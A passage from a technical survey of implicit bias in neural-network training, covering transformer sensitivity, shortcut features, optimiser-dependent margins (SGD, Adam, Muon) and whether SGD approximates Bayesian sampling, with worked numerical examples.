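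Layer normalisation, a standard component that divides the activations at each position by their spread across units, makes this possible in principle, because dividing by a very small spread greatly amplifies any difference. But the weights must keep the spread small on every input that needs amplifying, and very few weight settings do. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, do not have this difficulty with parity.

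*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compared transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with random weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. With initialisations used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

Average sensitivity can be a misleading guide to difficulty, as four functions of 101 bits show.

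| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs on which no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | none |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | none |
| Majority | 8.0 | 84% |
| Parity of all bits | 101 | none |

The majority function has a higher average sensitivity than the parity of three bits, but transformers learn it well. Flipping a single bit changes the majority only when the input has nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones.

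Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore studied how sensitivity varies across inputs. They proved that, with probability 1, a random transformer of width $D$ with $L$ layers has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs with zero sensitivity once $N$ is large enough. Functions that have no such inputs, including every parity, correspond to a set of weights with zero volume. This is a real bias and not just a matter of counting functions. If one picks a yes/no function uniformly at random, the expected number of zero-sensitivity inputs is only about one, and there is a 37% chance of none.

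The theorem concerns a single set of weights that must work on inputs of every length, and it may take effect only at great lengths. For a transformer with width 129 and two layers, the bound is $N^{27}$, which exceeds the total number of inputs, $2^N$, until $N$ reaches about 208, so the guarantee can't hold for ordinary inputs shorter than that. The theorem also rules out the "first bit" function for long inputs, although Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. In their experiments, trained transformers also learned majority but not parity. The bias towards low sensitivity was present before and after training.

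Low sensitivity may have practical benefits. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which lower sensitivity correlated with greater robustness and flatter minima, though this doesn't establish that low sensitivity causes either.

A transformer may fail to learn a function even when the function has a short description. Copying a sequence takes one line in most programming languages, but *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* reports that a standard transformer trained to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones. Changing how the network encoded positions helped on slightly longer sequences. Replacing its non-linear functions with ones optimised for longer copying extended the benefit but did not solve the problem. Copying sequences of any length may take a much longer program when it is written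 in a transformer's own operations, such as attention, than it does on an ordinary computer.

### Shortcuts

Real data usually contain several features that predict the label. In photographs of birds, for example, the background often shows water when the bird is a water bird. A classifier that relies on the background does well on these photographs but fails when a water bird is on land. A shortcut is a feature like this one, which is easy to learn and works on the training data but fails when conditions change.

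Shah and colleagues drew wide attention in 2020 to the harm that simplicity bias can do, and Paren credits them as the first to focus on it. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. They found that networks could rely on the simplest feature alone, even when a more complex one was more predictive, and that this could hurt generalisation. Common remedies, including ensembles of networks, did little to help.

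Hermann and colleagues later distinguished a feature's predictivity, the share of examples on which it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. Availability has no agreed formula, so experiments have to control it indirectly. Paren does this by varying the number of bits in a parity. A 4-bit parity that agrees with the label 60% of the time is highly available but weakly predictive, while a 12-bit parity that always agrees is highly predictive but hard for a network to extract.

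An available feature can suppress another partly because learning it shrinks the gradient. With the usual classification loss, the gradient from each example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5. If the network learns an easy feature first and reaches $p=0.99$, the gradient is 50 times smaller, which leaves little signal for learning a harder feature that predicts the same labels. If the easy feature is wrong on some examples, their gradients stay large. The network can reduce them by learning the harder feature or by memorising the exceptions.

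In one of Paren's experiments, the data had five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both models fitted about 99.9% of the data but mostly failed to use the strong feature when it had 10 or more bits. A majority vote of the weak features would be right only about 68% of the time, so a model that fitted nearly all its training data without the strong feature must have memorised many of the examples. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, though, both models could use a strong feature of up to 12 bits.

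When every training step used new examples, the models could not memorise them. The fully connected network then made better use of the strong feature, but the transformer often did worse than before, even over 100,000 steps. In another experiment, one feature was right 85% of the time and the reliability of a second varied. Both models learned to use the better feature once they had 80,000 examples. Enough data can therefore overcome a shortcut when the model is able to learn the better feature.

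The transformer was more robust to noisy labels than the fully connected network but did worse on long parities. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The experiments can't establish the cause, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and the two models differed in learning rate and regularisation.

### A price in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to calculate when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $r$ has a fixed cost $L_r$, the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, and a cost $c_r$ for every label, which is higher if the rule predicts labels less well. For $N$ examples, the total is

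$$J_r(N)=L_r+c_rN.$$

Suppose encoding a dataset's labels takes 100 bits plus 0.2 bits per example with a simple rule, and 1,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per example with a complex rule. For yes/no labels, these per-example amounts correspond to rules that are right about 96.9% and 99.4% of the time.

| Training examples | Simple rule | Complex rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,050 bits | simple |
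| 6,000 | 1,300 bits | 1,300 bits | equal |
| 20,000 | 4,100 bits | 2,000 bits | complex |

The complex rule requires 900 more bits at the outset but 0.15 fewer bits per example, so it uses fewer bits in total beyond $900/0.15=6{,}000$ examples. The switch happens earlier if the simple rule is less reliable and later if the complex rule is more complicated.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was 5 or higher. The digit's colour also predicted the label, but how it did so depended on which of two groups the image belonged to. Red meant a high digit and green a low one in the first group, and the colours were reversed in the second. The team trained small fully connected networks on datasets of different sizes. To see how much a network relied on each feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and measured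 how far accuracy fell.

In one version, colour alone gave the right answer for three quarters of the images, which all belonged to the same group. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. Networks relied on colour when data were scarce. With more data, they relied on shape and were more robust.

The other version had the opposite result. The groups were equally large, so colour alone was useless, and 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. Each image also had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels that revealed its group. A network that memorised the 100 watermark patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, but this would not work on images from a new group. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark when they had enough data to make it worthwhile. Here, limiting the data kept networks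 from relying on a complex feature that would not generalise.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many settings of noise and complexity. However, the networks switched less sharply than the theory implies, using both features for a while around the predicted point. The calculation allows only for rules that use completely separate features, whereas a real network can mix them. The test also covers only small networks and one family of tasks, partly because the calculation requires training many networks from scratch for each rule.

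Marty and colleagues estimate the fixed cost by training networks on data in which only one feature is informative and adding up the extra prediction errors, in bits, that occur before the network has learned the feature. By this measure, a simple rule is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The correlation therefore shows that how easily a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. It does not show that networks are biased toward short programs in any general sense.

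Sparse parity shows how large the difference can be. Specifying three inputs out of 100 takes about 17 bits. If a network guesses on the first 10,000 examples before it finds the right three, the same rule takes about 10,000 bits by this measure. Under the compression account, we can use that figure to predict when a network will learn the parity rather than a shortcut, but explaining why the figure is so high requires an analysis of the gradients, such as leap complexity.

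## How the optimiser chooses among solutions

Leap complexity describes plain SGD, but engineers train most large networks with Adam or, more recently, Muon. These optimisers can arrive at different functions even with the same architecture, data and starting weights. They can also learn the parts of a function in a different order. In practice, this order often matters more than the function they would eventually reach, because the theory of that final function applies only after very long training.

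### Why the weights keep growing

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss. For a linear model with score $w\cdot x$ and labels $y$ of +1 or −1, the loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. Suppose the data are separable, so some $w$ gives every training example a score with the right sign. Doubling this $w$ lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise the total loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. The classifications depend only on the direction of $w$.

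Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin,

$$\gamma_2(w)=\min_i\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|_2},$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $w$. Late in training, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. An example with a correct score of 10 therefore counts $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much as one with a score of 20. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so $w$ turns towards a combination of those examples with no negative coefficients. That is the condition for the largest margin. The theorem gives

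$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a correct score of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset.

Suppose a training set contains only $x=(3,1)$ with label +1 and its mirror image, $(-3,-1)$, with label −1. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gets both examples right when $3w_1+w_2$ is positive. With the loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, which has the same tail as the logistic loss but is easier to solve, every gradient lies along $(3,1)$. Starting from zero, gradient descent with very small steps gives $w(t)=(0.3,\,0.1)\ln(1+10t)$, which points along $(3,1)$ and has margin $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$.

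The direction of $w$ converges very slowly from other starting points. If $w$ starts at $(-1,3)$, the loss falls to $10^{-7}$ by $t=10^6$, but $w$ is still 32 degrees away from $(3,1)$. In general, the loss shrinks as $1/t$, while the error in direction shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. Soudry and colleagues suggest this helps explain why a classifier can keep improving long after its training error reaches zero. The slow convergence also means real training may stop far from the limit the theorem describes.

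### A norm for each optimiser

Among all steps of the same Euclidean length, gradient descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. Measuring length differently changes which step that is.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of $g^2$:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon}.$$

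The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If the gradient changes slowly, $m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt v$ is close to $|g|$, so every weight moves by about $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. This is nearly sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and lowers the loss fastest when no weight may move by more than $\eta$. The matching norm is $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute value of any weight.

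Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix $W$. It averages the gradients into a matrix $M$, writes this as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$ (the singular value decomposition), and replaces all the non-zero singular values in $\Sigma$ with 1:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top.$$

If $M$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gradient descent changes the first diagonal weight twice as much as the second, while Muon changes both equally. The norm that matches Muon is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the matrix.

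In the two-example problem, the gradient for $w_1$ is always three times the gradient for $w_2$. The factor of three appears in both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ and cancels in their ratio, so Adam with $\varepsilon=0$ moves both weights equally and ends in the direction $(1,1)$.

| Direction of $w$ | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin | Label given to $(-1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$ | 3.16 | 3.33 | −1 |
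| $(1,1)$ | 2.83 | 4 | +1 |

Both directions fit the training data, but they give different predictions for the new input $(-1,2)$. Muon would reach the same direction as gradient descent here, because a matrix with a single row has only one singular value, equal to the row's length.

### Margins in non-linear networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended these results beyond linear models. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, but the theorems also require smoothness. ReLU is not smooth because it has a kink at zero, which squaring it removes.

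For such networks, Adam favours a large $\ell_\infty$ margin. Muon favours a large margin relative to the biggest spectral norm of any layer. The conditions are fairly strict:

- Training uses all the data at every step, and the steps are infinitely small.
- The direction of the weights settles down, with every training example on the correct side by a positive margin.
- The learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. A rate of $1/t$ qualifies.
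- Adam has $\varepsilon=0$, and Muon computes $UV^\top$ exactly.

Even then, the theorems guarantee only that the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, so another direction could have a larger margin.

Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest $\ell_2$ margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Sign descent with momentum reached the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, followed by Adam with a somewhat smaller one. Ordinary ReLU networks behaved the same way, although the theorems don't cover them.

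### Adam's learning-rate schedule

The requirement that the learning rate fall quickly is essential for Adam. A later paper, *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), studied learning rates proportional to $t^\alpha$, where $\alpha=0$ is a constant rate.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | With three layers | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| below $1/L-1$ | below −0.67 | $\ell_\infty$, for smooth networks |
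| from $1/L-1$ to $1/L-1/2$ | −0.67 to −0.17 | $\ell_\infty$, if every weight keeps a fixed, non-zero share of the gradient |
| above $1/L-1/2$ | above −0.17 | a weighted $\ell_2$ margin that differs between runs |

A constant learning rate falls in the bottom row for any network with more than two layers. After $t$ steps, an early squared gradient still contributes to Adam's $v$, multiplied by $\beta_2^t$. In the bottom row, new squared gradients shrink faster than $\beta_2^t$, so the early ones continue to dominate $v$, and the ratios between its entries freeze. Each weight then has its own effective learning rate, fixed by its past gradients. The final direction has a large margin under a weighted $\ell_2$ norm that penalises a weight more if its early gradients were large.

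The loss also falls at a rate that hardly depends on the learning rate. The loss at step $t$ is roughly proportional to $\beta_2^{t/2}$, so with the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$ it halves about every 1,400 steps.

Gronich and Vardi proved that, in this regime, no squared norm describes where Adam ends up in deep linear networks. On a dataset of two examples, changing only the starting weights could move the final direction continuously across a whole region. In three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 digits, the $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest for $\alpha=-0.7$ and smallest for the constant and nearly constant rates, as predicted.

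Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant $\varepsilon$, Adam's steps are nearly proportional to $m$, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum and drifts towards a large $\ell_2$ margin. With the usual $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the digit networks showed this drift only late in training, and the schedules still ranked in the same order by $\ell_\infty$ margin at the end. It is therefore accurate to describe Adam as maximising the $\ell_\infty$ margin only for some schedules and, when $\varepsilon$ is positive, only for a limited period.

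### Small batches and momentum

The margin results above use the whole training set at every step. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) shows that with small batches, sign descent can fail to fit even two examples. In a simple version of the paper's counterexample, $(1,-0.5)$ has label +1 and $(0.5,-1)$ has label −1. A step on the first example moves $w$ along $(1,-1)$, and a step on the second moves it along $(-1,1)$. If $w$ starts at zero, it stays on one line, and no point on that line classifies both examples correctly. A single step from zero using the full gradient moves $w$ along $(1,1)$, which classifies both correctly.

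Momentum helps because it averages gradients from several batches before the optimiser takes their signs or replaces their singular values. For linear classifiers, Li and colleagues proved that the margin approaches at least

$$\gamma-2(1-\beta_1)\,m(m^2-1)R,$$

provided this number is positive. Here $\gamma$ is the largest possible margin, $m$ is the number of batches in one pass through the data, and $R$ bounds the size of the inputs. The guarantee is very cautious. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed $2R$, ten batches per pass would require $\beta_1$ of about 0.999 or more. In their simulation of normalised SGD with ten batches, $\beta_1=0.99$ was already enough to reach the full-batch solution, $\beta_1=0.5$ got only part of the way, and training without momentum failed to reach it.

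Training with one example per step and no momentum can lead to a different kind of solution than full-batch training does. On a specially constructed dataset, Li and colleagues found that the final direction depended on how many examples each class had. The examples closest to the boundary, which determine the full-batch solution, had no special influence.

### When Muon loses its spectral bias

Computing $UV^\top$ exactly is expensive, so practical versions of Muon approximate it. They divide the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm (the $\ell_2$ norm of all its entries) plus a constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-7}$. They then apply a polynomial to the singular values five times:

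$$p(s)=3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5.$$

This procedure, called Newton–Schulz iteration, pushes singular values roughly towards 1. But if the gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the singular values are still tiny after the division. Only the linear term of the polynomial then matters, so five rounds multiply every singular value by about $3.4445^5\approx485$, and the step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that practical Muon therefore ends at the largest Frobenius margin on separable linear problems.

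Their simplest example has a single $2\times2$ input with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. The largest Frobenius margin requires diagonal weights in the ratio 2:1, and the largest spectral margin requires equal ones. In simulations with a positive $\varepsilon$ and five iterations, the ratio approached 2. With $\varepsilon$ set to zero, five iterations of the polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the weaker direction gets the larger weight. Exact orthogonalisation would give the spectral solution, with a ratio of 1.

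Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by using a different polynomial, $\tfrac32s-\tfrac12s^3$, and increasing the number of iterations during training. Their formula requires 69 iterations at step one million.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary training runs. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, inputs of length 1 and the logistic loss, it requires a learning rate below one billionth. The paper's simulations used much larger steps and still showed the effect, so this condition is probably stricter than necessary. But the gradient must still become small compared with $\varepsilon$, which happens only very late in training on data the model can fit perfectly.

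### Learning every direction at once

Muon's effect on the order of learning appears much earlier. Gradient descent from small weights learns the directions of a two-layer linear network in order of strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared this with spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum. Since it sets all the singular values of each step to 1, both layers grow at the same constant speed in every direction. Starting from almost zero, the network's strength in a direction with target strength $s$ is

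$$a(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

If two directions have $s=4$ and $s=1$, both reach strength 1 at $t=1$. The weak direction is then fully learned, while the strong one is a quarter learned and finishes at $t=2$. Training is fast because the network never stalls at a saddle point, but there is also no stage at which it has learned only the strongest direction. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same change in a simplified attention layer, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns all of them at once.

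Learning features at equal speeds can help when an important feature is rare. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied imbalanced data, where gradient descent learns the dominant components before the others. They proved that, in linear and bilinear models, spectral descent learns all the components at equal rates. In experiments on various imbalanced datasets, Muon and the related optimiser Shampoo generalised better than gradient descent.

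### The digit and the pixel

Whether equal learning helps depends on which feature is the strong one, as an experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues illustrates. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so a convolutional network could classify the image by the digit's shape or the pixel's position. To find out which it used, they tested it on digits without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

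The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon before it began to use the pixel. By the end of training, when the two features conflicted, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the networks differed in how much weight they gave each feature.

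Making the pixel brighter reversed the result. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so SGD learns it first and reaches higher accuracy than Muon on plain digits. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns this shortcut first, and Muon does better because it learns the digit at the same time as the shortcut. Earlier work had argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it more vulnerable to shortcuts than Adam or Muon, but this experiment shows that this is true only when the shortcut is the stronger feature.

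The comparison uses the best accuracy each network reached on plain digits during training. Someone without shortcut-free images to test on would not know when to stop training, and might see less of SGD's advantage.

### Shared structure

Learning in order of strength can also help a network find one rule that covers many cases. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task that has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but the four target vectors are the same for every source and destination. Each source and destination has its own linear layer, and all signals pass through one shared hidden layer. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

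SGD and spectral descent both fitted the 14 pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen pairs, while the spectral descent network mostly failed on them. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, matching the four numbers, and a clearly higher effective rank after spectral descent.

A representation that serves every pair receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than one that serves a single pair. Spectral descent removes this advantage by giving every direction in a step the same size.

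They also trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that go round a cycle of eight numbers with a fixed skip. A skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The training data contained skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD predicted sequences with the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. Transformers trained with Adam and AdamW also seemed to miss the rule shared by all the skips. SGD kept its advantage with three or four attention heads per layer, and when −1 was the unseen skip.

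However, the advantage disappeared after several ordinary changes to the model. SGD no longer generalised to the unseen skip when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or fully connected layers, or made the attention heads smaller. Practical transformers nearly always use cross-entropy, layer normalisation and fully connected layers. The experiment therefore shows that the optimiser can determine whether a transformer finds a common rule, but it's weak evidence that SGD would find more such rules in a real language model.

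### Noise can restore the order

The theory of equal learning assumes exact gradients. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that noise from small batches brings back some of the preference for strong directions. In their model, each direction moves according to the sign of its gradient $a$ plus random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average step is

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sign}(a+\text{noise})\big]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

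where erf is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero. Suppose two directions have gradients of 0.4 and 0.1. Without noise, both move at speed 1. With $\sigma=1$, their average speeds are 0.31 and 0.08, almost the same 4:1 ratio as the gradients. In a two-layer linear network, the stronger direction then finishes first, though without the long pauses of gradient descent. The separation becomes more pronounced in deeper networks.

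In a vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, smaller batches produced weight matrices with lower effective rank, as the theory suggests. The effect was much smaller in a language model with 162 million weights, where quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by 0.6%. Effective rank at the end of training is also only indirect evidence about the order in which the model learned.

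Noise doesn't always restore the behaviour of SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues also used small batches (64 images per step in the digit-and-pixel experiment and 14 examples in the routing task), but their networks still learned differently under Muon and spectral descent. Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions and large compared with the gradient, which may not be true of real batches.

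## How much of the starting preference survives training

The choice of optimiser can change which function a network learns, but random weights already favour some functions before training begins. If gradient descent found each function about as often as randomly redrawing the weights until they fit the data does, this initial preference (the prior over functions) would explain most of what trained networks do, and the optimiser would mainly speed up the search.

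### Training as approximate sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea by comparing two probabilities:

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},\qquad P_{SGD}(f\mid S)=\Pr\big[\text{training on }S\text{ ends at }f\big].$$

The first, called the Bayesian posterior, is the probability that the crude learner finds $f$. Here $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set $S$. The second is a probability over random starting weights and random batches.

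The main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits labelled odd or even, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test digits, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. To estimate $P_{SGD}$, the team trained the network a million times and stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. Drawing random weights until a network fits all 10,000 digits is infeasible, so the team estimated $P_B$ with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches an infinitely wide network with random weights. They conditioned it on the training labels and drew a million functions from it.

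The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two probabilities of each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only $10^{-30}$. The two samples shared 913 functions, which covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two probabilities also correlated for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and for other optimisers, including Adam.

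The match is less surprising than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. Suppose only three images are hard, and a learner gets them wrong with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It labels all three correctly with probability $0.7\times0.8\times0.9=0.504$ and misses only the first with probability $0.3\times0.8\times0.9=0.216$. The three error probabilities determine the probabilities of all eight labellings. Two learners with similar error rates on each image will therefore assign similar probabilities to hundreds of functions.

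### What "almost" concedes

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" qualifies its answer partly because training settings affect the result. With Adam and the logistic loss, average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size reduced it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they are tiny compared with the 50% error of a random labelling. They separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. That distinction is fair, but a setting that more than doubles the error matters a great deal to anyone who uses the network.

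The agreement also depends on a strong preference. Mingard and colleagues argue that if one function occupies vastly more of weight space than another, training from a random point will probably reach it more often too, even though gradient descent doesn't sample. Smaller differences in volume should make the match worse. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, which weakens the posterior's preference for low-error functions, average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for training. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws but only 24.3% of the training runs.

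Another limitation is that the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network. Lee and colleagues had proved that even at infinite width, training every layer doesn't generally sample from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues measured the difference on the digits by also sampling from the kernel limit of gradient descent. Its average error was similar, at 1.69%, but the functions it found covered only 77.5% of the Gaussian process draws and 65.8% of the SGD runs.

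### Searching for weights at random

Running the crude learner on a real network avoids the infinite-width approximation, but this random search quickly becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Coin flips fit 16 yes/no labels once in 65,536 attempts on average and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion, and the number of attempts a network needs also grows exponentially.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used this method on training sets of at most 32 images. In one test, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, random search averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD 83.6%. Chiang and colleagues had used this range in 2023 and concluded that the optimiser's bias is only a secondary effect. But such large weights produce large outputs, so the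 loss is tiny once the labels are right. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops with a small margin. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while random search stayed about the same because rescaling a ReLU network's layers doesn't change the labels it predicts.

Guessing would give an error of about 50% on this task. Random search cuts the error to 17%, and this reduction comes from the architecture and its prior. Well-initialised SGD cuts it to 4%. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from weights that random search had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

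They then varied the networks' size. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under random search, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse under random search and no better under SGD, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. These results hold for a few dozen images at most. With plenty of data, deeper networks often generalise well, and random search can't show whether the prior is responsible.

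*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of random search to how weights encode functions. In its experiments, Chiang and colleagues' result held with a different loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Some weights in ordinary networks fit the training data but generalise badly, though uniform sampling rarely finds them. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also tries to explain generalisation by the model rather than the training algorithm.

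The amount of training data may explain why SGD clearly beat random search on 16 images but nearly matched the Gaussian process on 10,000. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* studied training sets between these sizes, using sampling to estimate how many weight settings of a binary network give each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues similarly found that $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ matched more closely with 20,000 digits than with 1,000.

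Nobody can run the direct test on a large network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) puts the chance of drawing one particular trained network at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This figure covers only the region of weight space around that one solution, so the total probability of all weights that fit the data could be much higher.

### Initialisation memory

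Another way to study what survives training is to change the starting weights and see whether the finished network differs. Das and colleagues did this with the initialisation scale $\sigma_w$. They define initialisation memory as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across scales:

$$\text{Mem}=\max_{\sigma_w}\,\mathbb E[\text{accuracy}]-\min_{\sigma_w}\,\mathbb E[\text{accuracy}],$$

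where each average runs over random seeds and everything else in the training recipe stays fixed.

They trained a nine-layer residual network, an image classifier with connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10. The main grid combined 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, giving 6,250 networks. Every optimiser started with a learning rate of 0.001, which fell gradually over 300 passes through the data. In each run, they tested the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out images.

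With SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although average training accuracy was at least 99.5% throughout. The gap was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Networks that started with larger weights still had larger weights after training with SGD, while the other three optimisers brought all the networks to a similar weight norm.

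The starting preference does not always survive SGD. A standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, reached 94.2% at both the smallest and the largest scale. Das and colleagues tested this recipe only at those two scales.

In deeper networks, the measure also reflects failure to train. A 56-layer network trained with SGD had a similar gap of 24.2 points, but at the largest scale it fitted only 61% of its training images. Its low test accuracy therefore comes partly from this failure and partly from learning a function that generalizes poorly.

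### Three clocks for forgetting

In the two-weight model $a=vw$, a network can fit its data and still depend on its starting scale. Training with infinitely small steps never changes $D=v^2-w^2$, so two networks that start with different values of $D$ can learn the same function but end with different weights. More training would not bring those weights closer together.

Real steps have a finite size. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, one step of size $\eta$ gives $v-\eta gw$ and $w-\eta gv$. Squaring and subtracting gives

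$$D_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,D.$$

The terms in $\eta$ cancel, so $D$ shrinks only at order $\eta^2$. Once the network fits the data, $g$ averages zero, but small batches can still make it fluctuate with a variance proportional to $1/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ acts faster and shrinks $D$ by a factor of about $1-2\eta\lambda$ per step. Adam gives $v$ and $w$ different step sizes, so the terms in $\eta$ no longer cancel. Das and colleagues therefore measure progress with three running totals over the training steps $k$:

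$$\mathcal T_{SGD}=\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2,\qquad \mathcal T_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_k\eta_k,\qquad \mathcal T_{adapt}=\sum_k\eta_k.$$

The table applies the first clock to their SGD runs without weight decay. Like their estimates, it does not account for the gradual decrease in the learning rate.

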